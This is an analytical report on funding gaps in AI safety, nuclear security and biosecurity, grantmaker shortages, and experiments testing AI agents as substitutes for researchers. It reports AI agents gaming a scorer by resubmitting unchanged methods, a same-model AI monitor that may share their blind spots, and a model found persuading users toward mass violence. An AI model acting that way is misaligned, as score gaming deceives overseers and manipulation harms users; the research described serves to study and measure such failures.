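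If the minimum score for funding is 1, the organisation has room for $1.5m, although its expected gap is $2m. The room would be $1m with a minimum score of 2 and $2m with a minimum of 0.7. If the chance of finding the new team fell to 30%, the team's score would drop to 0.6, and the room at a minimum score of 1 would fall to $1m.

The table undervalues surplus money, because the organisation could save it for the following year. The advisor could also ask the other foundation whether it plans to give. The room for funding would be $1m if it does and $2m if it doesn't. But if two funders each wait for the other to give, the organisation may get nothing.

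The organisation sets its planned budget and has a reason to be ambitious, and the scores are the advisor's judgement. Two careful advisors could easily reach estimates of room for funding that differ by a factor of two.

### Estimates for nuclear security

In July 2023, Ruhl estimated the cost of the work he most wanted nuclear donors to fund, research on how the United States, Russia and China can deter one another. He thought one institution could do a good small project for $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and that spending $1m to $10m a year across several think tanks and universities would be more transformative. He based these figures on earlier grants and on conversations with experts and possible grantees.

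This is an estimate of cost, which is only part of the method above. Ruhl did not work out what the institutions already had or what other donors would give them. He favoured neglected work instead of scoring projects. He searched a database of grants and found that at most a thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy paid for work on what happens after a first nuclear strike. Total giving was $47m a year, so this work received less than $1.6m, and three projects at $500,000 each would nearly double that.

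Ruhl also estimated what successful advocacy can return. He assumed that foundations had spent $10m on the work behind the 1991 law to secure Soviet weapons, and that they deserved 10% of the credit for the $5bn the government later spent. That gives a return of 50 government dollars per foundation dollar. He called the 10% subjective, and the law was a famous success. If one project in 20 did as well and the rest achieved nothing, the return would be 2.5 government dollars.

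Founders Pledge has an interest in these estimates because it runs its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. In a summary of the guide, Ruhl recommends giving to that fund because many of these projects need a funder to help shape them. The full guide is more even-handed, and mentions that general nuclear organisations, such as the Ploughshares Fund or the Nuclear Threat Initiative, may suit donors who disagree with its conclusions.

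Later grants suggest that the field can use sums of this size, though they are not evidence that the money reduced the danger. Founders Pledge reports that in January 2024 the fund's managers found outside donors to give $2.5m to a Carnegie Endowment project called Averting Armageddon. It also reports that in 2025 the Pacific Forum received $250,000 towards a new dialogue between the United States, Russia and China.

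Longview's figure of over $68m in promising proposals is closer to an estimate for the whole field because it comes from real applicants. The funders awarded $5.4m, and the remaining $62.6m is about twice what Ruhl expected all nuclear philanthropy to total each year after MacArthur left. But some applicants may have found money elsewhere, and the funders have not published how they ranked the proposals.

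The group also has little left to spend. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2m to launch it, so the first round left less than $5m. Longview Philanthropy reports that the group held a second call for proposals in May 2026. Unless members have added money, that round can't be much larger than the first.

The two advisors' estimates are not independent. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) names Founders Pledge and Longview as founding members of the group. One of the two outside experts who reviewed Ruhl's guide also helps run Longview's nuclear programme.

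### Estimates for AI safety

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the organisation's reasons for five AI grants totalling about $1.16m, including $200,000 from its community of donors.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters, Berlin | $301,600 | coordination among about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organisations |
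| Apart Research | $200,000 | a six-month task force on manipulation, also for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | $100,000 | polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | a public dashboard for comparing test results |

Most of the reasoning concerns timing. The EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and lacked its own capacity to measure manipulation. Paying for tests before that date would help the office use its powers from the start. The same grant six months later would probably have scored lower, even if FAR.AI's budget had not changed. Founders Pledge also argued that defending the British institutions now would cost much less than rebuilding them later, though it gave figures for neither.

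One reason to trust FAR.AI was its finding that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although the model refused when users directly asked for help with it. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests and cut this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points.

Founders Pledge raises money for the fund that made most of these grants, so its account is partly promotional. Still, the grants show that small gaps remain even in a well-funded field. The average grant was about $233,000, which is a small sum for Coefficient Giving but enough to pay for a small team.

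Coefficient Giving's public estimates cover how much its staff can spend, not how much more money individual AI safety organisations could use. While advertising a grantmaking job in May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, estimated that the new hire would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m.

### Biosecurity, and who checks the advisors

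For biosecurity, the published evidence consists mostly of grants already made, including the $150m from Coefficient Giving in 2026. None of the four organisations seems to have published a total for good proposals it had to turn down, as the nuclear group did. Muehlhauser mentioned in his post that the foundation's biosecurity team was also hiring, but left the case for it to colleagues. Past grants are a poor guide to how much more money the field could use, because a funder that has just given $150m may have used up the best opportunities or found more. Figures from an open call showing the amounts requested and rejected would be much more useful.

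Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, has tried to check the advisors' work. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) assessed a Longview fund through which the public could support work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. He found that before making a grant, Longview asked whether another funder would pay for the project. Many of the fund's grants went to projects that other donors would have supported anyway, so the effect of a donation depended partly on what those donors did with the money they saved.

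Townsend found no good reason to prefer this fund to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Giving What We Can planned to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. The evaluation took only about ten working days per organisation, including planning. He saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded. Projects that narrowly miss funding are the best evidence of what another dollar would buy, so the evaluation was weakest on that question, which was the one donors most needed answered.

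Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund in 2022 and written its publicity. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy general support* (2024) records a $15.2m grant for Longview's running costs, so the largest funder in AI safety also funds an organisation that advises other donors.

Both of the recommended funds are now closing. Longview Philanthropy's fund had given away more than $3.5m from over 2,000 donors since August 2022. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that it is better placed to advise major donors. That makes sense if staff time is scarce, because the fund moved less than $1m a year and Muehlhauser expects one new grantmaker to move over 30 times as much.

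Small donors may now have to wait for their money to be granted. Under Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations that arrived before October 2026 went to the two funds' final rounds. Giving What We Can planned to evaluate Longview's nuclear fund in 2026 and others in early 2027. It will probably hold some later donations until it has finished these evaluations, according to its *Risks and Resilience Fund*. It has also stopped recommending Founders Pledge's fund, solely because it now lists only advisors it has examined, according to its *Founders Pledge*.

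| Field | Advisor or funder | Date | Published figure | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | Ruhl, for Founders Pledge | July 2023 | $250,000 to $10m a year for one research programme | runs a fund for such projects |
| Nuclear security | Longview Philanthropy | 2026 | over $68m of promising proposals, $5.4m awarded | raises money for its nuclear fund |
| AI safety | Founders Pledge | first half of 2026 | about $1.16m in five grants | raises money for the fund that made most of them |
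| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | May 2026 | over $30m in a new grantmaker's first year | was hiring |
| All three | Townsend, for Giving What We Can | November 2023 | no total, an equal split between two funds | had started one of the funds |

### Is the money waiting for grantmakers?

Muehlhauser argued that grant money goes unspent because too few people can assess projects. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to in a round, so if a strong candidate declines, the post may stay empty.

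Delaying a grant loses only part of its value, though. If $30m spent a year late does 20% less good, a grantmaker who prevents the delay adds the equivalent of $6m. That is still far more than the cost of employing them, but much less than the headline figure. The grantmaker would add even less if colleagues could have made some of the same grants.

Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide supports this, though he spent only 20 minutes on it and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1bn in 2026, each handles $17m to $33m on average. By Hazell's rough count, Coefficient Giving's staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew 2 to 2.5-fold in the next three years, or 26 to 36% a year. The foundation's recent AI grants have grown far faster. Hazell thought it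 had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Marcus Abramovitch, a reader, doubted that 50 grantmakers were too few for AI safety. He calculated that, with an estimated 1,400 people working in the field, each grantmaker would cover 28 of them, or fewer than three organisations if a typical one has ten staff. He added that many of these people work at companies or government bodies that don't need grants, and he expected renewals for established groups such as MATS and Redwood to take little time.

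One of the foundation's grantmakers replied, in a personal capacity, that a better comparison would count people who could work in the field if funded. Grantmakers also help grantees plan and hire, and their work brings in new people. Abramovitch was not convinced and answered that if the foundation has plenty of money and struggles to find things to fund, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

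His ratio is weak evidence either way. A field trying to triple in size needs more grantmakers per worker than one that mostly renews old grants, and nobody in the exchange knew how many hours a typical grant took.

### Why five good organisations might still want money

The writer Scott Alexander objected more concretely, naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10m well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. That would total $50m, more than a new grantmaker's expected $30m, and Coefficient Giving already knew all five. He offered the list as a quick illustration and gave no budget for each organisation.

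Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to recommend grants and has sometimes hired him. He argued that if this quick method works, Coefficient Giving could use it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and donors should stop supporting it.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap.

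| Reason for the gap | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants more of its income to come from other donors | other donors |
| It could use more money, but with less benefit per dollar than the foundation requires | projects that meet the standard |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant, and the foundation can't check every grantee every few months | grantmakers' time |
| It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant | grantmakers' time |

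Only the last two support his claim that AI safety is short of grantmakers. An organisation that wants other donors would still need them however many people Coefficient Giving hired. An organisation whose next project falls below the standard would still be below it after a longer investigation. Muehlhauser added that some gaps might not exist, because Alexander might not have heard about a recent grant. Another reader noted that the foundation had funded almost all of the five, most of them in the past year. Founders Pledge has also supported Tarbell, which its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists as a grantee.

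Outsiders can't settle the argument without knowing how much of the $50m falls under each reason. If $40m were in the queue, the foundation would urgently need staff. If $40m were below its standard, Alexander and Muehlhauser would be disagreeing only about how good the projects were. One reader suggested that the foundation tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. That would take little effort and would help other donors avoid projects that Coefficient Giving had examined and rejected.

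Muehlhauser's answer about the quick method was that the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and creating projects. He also knew of problems with some of the fund's grantees. The fund's method could still help Coefficient Giving with the queue, because temporary staff could check whether known grantees needed more funding, leaving permanent staff more time for new projects. Another reader pointed out that funders in other fields commonly use part-time outside reviewers.

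### Why not lower the standard?

People in the discussion used "the bar" to mean three things: how good a project must be, how thoroughly the foundation must check it, and how good a new grantmaker must be. Lowering one doesn't necessarily lower the others.

A reader called Buhl asked how thoroughly grantmakers should investigate projects. Suppose each grant is $1m. A full investigation takes four weeks and 80% of the projects it approves succeed, while a quick one takes a week and 60% succeed. In 40 weeks, a grantmaker can make ten carefully checked grants and get eight successes, or 40 quick ones and get 24. The careful grantmaker spends $30m less, so quick checks are better unless each $1m saved would later produce more than about 0.53 successes. Careful checks therefore make sense for someone who expects good projects to be available next year, but not for someone who thinks money will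 be nearly useless by then.

The calculation assumes that failed projects do no harm. A commenter argued for care by citing the foundation's past grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight. If each failure did as much harm as a success did good, the quick method, with its 16 failures, would have a net gain equal to eight successes. The careful method's net gain would equal six, with $30m left over. Hazell replied to Buhl in June that AI safety funders seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Critics may therefore already be getting part of what they wanted.

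The dispute over hiring was sharper. According to a rejection email that an applicant posted, the foundation received more than 1,500 applications for its grantmaker and generalist jobs. Even ten hires would have meant only about one for every 150 applications. A reader asked why the foundation didn't offer a job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but would not hire people below its standard, partly because managers' time was scarce, and the reader suggested hiring more managers.

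Alexander had taken an earlier reply from Hazell to mean that grantmakers needed six or more years' experience. Hazell disagreed. He said grantmakers need not be senior, but that experienced people who can manage others are much scarcer than bright young applicants. Muehlhauser wrote that generalist jobs often suit recent graduates and named four his team had hired, though a reader noted that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. AI safety research is also short of supervisors.

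Peter Slattery, another reader, proposed letting more people start with very small grants or part-time work, then giving larger budgets to those who did best. This would test judgement more directly than an application form, and a mistake with $10,000 matters much less than one with $10m. The newcomers would still need supervision, but a funder could measure how much time that took before expanding the scheme.

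### Does finding a founder count as using money?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what grantmakers should do. Muehlhauser has moved his team towards identifying organisations the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors, then recruiting founders and helping them start. The team closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the foundation's technical team, similarly writes in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals rather than choosing between those he has.

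An organisation that doesn't exist has no planned budget, so the usual method gives it no room for funding. The room in AI safety amounts to perhaps a few lists like Alexander's if advisors count only existing groups, but it is far larger if they include everything a grantmaker could persuade someone to start. Muehlhauser acknowledged that creating projects takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. A grantmaker who spent most of the year creating projects would probably give out less money than one who renewed large grants, so $30m is a poor measure of the job's value.

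Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought that AI safety had plenty of money and few strong applicants. A foundation that only sorted applications would then need fewer grantmakers, and the case for hiring more depends on whether they can create good projects. Scher expected this to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified much confidence that grantmakers could do it. Buhl, who had done some work helping new organisations start, thought it was usually better to found one project yourself than to persuade others to found a few, because it's hard to pass on a vision and a talented founder is often already doing something as useful.

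Muehlhauser says the approach has had strong success so far, including with founders from outside the foundation's usual circle, but he did not publish a list. Hazell's best-known example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the programme that became MATS. That programme already existed as a student side project, so the grant is better evidence for backing promising newcomers early than for recruiting founders to fill a gap. Scher's doubt would be easier to answer if the foundation published how many founders it had approached, how many organisations they had started, and their previous work.

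Organisations that want to depend less on Coefficient Giving need money from other donors now, and Muehlhauser says such money is scarcer than the foundation's. Someone with $10m could ask METR or Apollo for its budget, ask Coefficient Giving why it had not funded all of it, and fund the part that needed a second donor.

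## Compute, laboratories and AI assistants as substitutes for researchers

A donor who can't find more researchers to pay could instead fund equipment that helps existing researchers do more, or AI systems that do part of their work. Equipment usually needs its own staff. AI assistants look more promising, and several teams tested them carefully in 2026, but the results varied widely by task.

### Equipment needs people too

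For much AI safety research, computing is cheap compared with salaries. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make small language models behave better. They tried roughly 150 training methods for each of ten problems, and each method could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, which comes to about 750 hours in total. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the training would cost about $2,250, less than a tenth of the $24,000 that MATS will give each fellow for computing from January 2027.

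Larger models need more computing power. The same team kept 12 agents running for a week on each of two models, one with 32bn parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other with 72bn. A computing grant or a public computing centre could support such work on models that anyone can download. Neither can provide access to a company's unreleased models, and neither helps much if an organisation has no one free to design the experiments.

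Funding a laboratory means paying salaries for as long as it operates. If the UK's planned AI biosecurity laboratory hired about 40 people with its initial funding, keeping them would later cost about £5m a year, and without that money its machines would go unused. High-containment laboratories can also wait years for regulators' permission, as Boston University's did.

Pathogen monitoring has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a network of cities buys ten sequencing machines at $500,000 each. Each machine needs three people to collect samples, run it and judge whether an unfamiliar sequence matters. At $120,000 a person, wages come to $3.6m a year, and within 17 months their total exceeds the $5m spent on the machines.

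For arms control, the equivalent is a test site where specialists try out inspection methods on mock warheads. If one cost $2m to equip and employed eight people at $120,000 each, its first year would cost about $3m, or a ninth of all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. Staff would be harder to find than money, because only someone with a security clearance can judge whether an instrument would reveal secrets about a real warhead. The test also achieves little unless another government accepts the method as fair.

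### AI agents on problems with a score

AI assistants could reduce the need for staff. Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each copy read other agents' survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and then trained a small model. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other copies to see.

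The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. The program combined scores from three to five tests, and a method that made no progress on even one of them got a total of zero. The rules banned training on test questions and copying answers from a stronger model. The team also discarded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

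For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen, but the improvement was partial. In trial runs on agreeing with mistaken users, the complete set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper about at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost $128 for that time at $4 an hour each, excluding the graphics processors. One researcher cost $1,200 for the full eight hours.

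The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. A fairer test would give people the same 48 hours and let them revise.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence on whether agents need guidance. The team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. For this kind of task, an experienced person's opening suggestion had no measurable benefit.

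People still chose the faults, found or built the tests, and checked that each test measured what it should. The rest of the checking was automatic. One AI monitor read every method's code before training, and another later searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents it was checking, so it could share their blind spots, and the true rate may be higher. Chen and Kirchner also have ties to Anthropic, which sells the model, though the team has published its code and tests.

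In a test closer to a company's real problem, the team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training examples for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, however much computing they had, because the early version was not public.

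### The same model on open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Opus 4.8 a harder task, which was to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so that it could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, extra money for graphics processors and open access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

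Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

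The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with their results. They dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers rejected repeated drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, so a larger grant would not have helped.

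Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. But the faults were basic, and a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, had nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

Opus 4.8 did well in one experiment and badly in the other. The main difference was that Chen's agents received a reliable score after each attempt, while Kirgis's agents got no usable feedback on whether a line of research was worth continuing. Making that judgement is a large part of a senior researcher's job, and AI safety organisations say they can't find senior researchers.

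### More code than finished software

Studies of programming, a big part of technical AI safety work, have much larger samples. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, before that tool was common. The tools' effect shrank at each step towards a finished product.

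| Measure of output | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Changes proposed for a shared project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

The economists estimated that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human work that follows it is 0.25. In the formula given earlier, with equal weights, that would cap the gain at 26% even if AI output were unlimited. Their model has several stages and different weights, so the exact cap differs, but the gains from extra AI output clearly level off soon. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

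The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the gains may partly reflect who adopted them and when. The comparison also covers only software. Finished releases are a better measure of useful work than lines of code, but neither measures whether anyone learned anything from a safety experiment.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to shared code. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

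Monthly pull requests per developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues put the gain at 46%. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The pull requests did not get smaller, so developers were not simply splitting their work into more pieces. Gains were similar for junior and senior engineers, contrary to what AI safety employers expect. But the measure counts proposed changes and gives little information about who had to correct them.

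Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, and many of those reviews became approvals without comment. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 39 had a written comment from a human reviewer and 61 did not. By April 2026 there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, of which about 65 had such a comment and 245 did not.

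The company filled the gap with automatic review, which covered 84% of changes. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. For a safety team, an unnoticed error in an experiment could be worse than a slow experiment, because other researchers may rely on the result.

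The tools are cheap. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main tool. At that rate, a nonprofit with ten research engineers would pay about $103,000 a year. If the tools raised the amount of finished work by 30%, as in the GitHub study, they would do the work of three more engineers, who would cost almost $1.2m at the middle of METR's salary range. AI tools are therefore worth buying even if the smaller estimates are right. But once everyone has them, the next $100,000 buys much less, and the company's spending per pull request had already risen more than tenfold in nine months.

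### Novices in a laboratory

Work on pathogens requires skill with living cells and equipment as well as knowledge. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run a trial of how much that knowledge helps beginners in the lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial held in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but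 no instruction in the methods, and the assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6-fold. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and the AI group also had more people succeed at almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have had no effect.

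Hong and colleagues designed the trial to measure the danger that AI might help an untrained person make a pathogen. For a donor who wants more biosecurity research, it also tests whether AI can replace technical training. If everyone had attended every session, the participants would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. That is about 2,650 hours, or more than a working year, for each person who completed the core tasks. Any improvement in AI that let a donor hire untrained staff would also increase the danger.

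The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. When given the problem, 2026 models gave more accurate advice. So lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and a new trial might find a larger benefit. But better advice doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out, and nobody seems to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists.

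The benefit of AI is already much clearer for work on a computer than for work in a laboratory. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study from the same year of eight sets of digital biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A biosecurity team could therefore use AI for reading genetic data sooner than for growing cells.

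### Why checking becomes the limit

In all these experiments, someone or something had to judge whether the output was good. Suppose a researcher needs 30 hours to produce a result and ten to check it. If an AI system produces the results and takes up almost none of the researcher's time, the researcher can check four in the 40 hours that one used to take. The gain depends on how many of the four are sound.

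| Share of AI results that are sound | Sound results in 40 hours if a check takes 10 hours | Sound results in 40 hours if a check takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 40 |
| Half | 2 | 20 |
| A quarter | 1 | 10 |
| One in 40 | 0.1 | 1 |

If checks take ten hours and only a quarter of the results are sound, the AI system saves no time, but if checks take an hour, the researcher can tolerate many bad results. Checking the work of Chen's agents took very little effort because a program scored each model, so it didn't matter that most methods were worse than the best. Kirgis's team could study only two papers because it had to rely on experts who spent days on each.

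AI output can also take longer to check than human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code-review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If the ten-hour check took longer by the same proportion, the researcher could finish at most 3.6 results in 40 hours instead of four.

AI systems can do some of the checking, but it is hard to know how much to trust them. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's experiment found many of the right faults, but both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether they would have recognised a good one. One of the reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A funder could test AI reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak papers that experts had already graded, which would cost far less than a new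 research programme.

More AI output increases the need for people who can judge it, and AI safety already has too few supervisors. Paying for better tests would ease this shortage more than paying for more agents. A 48-hour run by Chen's five agents costs about $960, excluding the graphics processors. At that price, $10m would buy more than 10,000 runs, far more than researchers have good tests for.

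### How far each field could automate its work

AI safety has the most to gain because so much of its technical work happens on computers. Agents can already search for fixes to faults that a test can measure. They are less useful for faults that nobody has thought to test for, or for those that appear only after a model has worked for days, which make each experiment much longer. Chen and colleagues expect progress on such faults to lag behind progress in AI capabilities. None of the experiments covers policy work, which is a large part of what McAleese counted as non-technical. An assistant can draft a briefing, but a legislator may care more about who endorses it.

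In biosecurity, searching for ideas is easier to automate than testing them. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found 3,500 examples of one kind of enzyme and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. Anthropic says this could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Its researchers still don't know what the highlighted sequences do, and a biologist from Copenhagen says his unpublished work had already described them.

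How much time AI saves depends on how much of a project is spent outside the laboratory. If a two-year project consists of six months of reading, design and analysis and 18 months of physical tests, eliminating the first part would shorten it by a quarter. AI could save more by choosing better experiments, so that fewer fail. In work with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out 100 tasks that test whether agents can read raw laboratory data, which is often ambiguous. Agents would need that skill to run such rounds unsupervised.

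Robots could take over some of the physical work too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes A-Lab, which combines robots and software to make new materials. A January 2026 correction revised the claims about how new A-Lab's materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. The survey also cites a study of microscope work in which AI models that answered questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Until robots improve, more money for biosecurity experiments will mostly have to pay for technicians.

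Nuclear policy has the least to gain from these substitutes. AI systems can translate Russian documents, compare treaty drafts or search satellite pictures for new missile silos, which would help small think tanks that can't afford many analysts. But analysts would still have to confirm the findings, and some of the evidence is secret. An inspector's conclusions matter because both governments agreed to admit the inspector and accept the rules of the visit. If one country's software flagged a violation, the other could accuse its rival of tampering with it, so both would have to agree on the software as well as the inspections. AI tools for the few experts in the field would therefore take up only a small part of a nuclear donor's budget.
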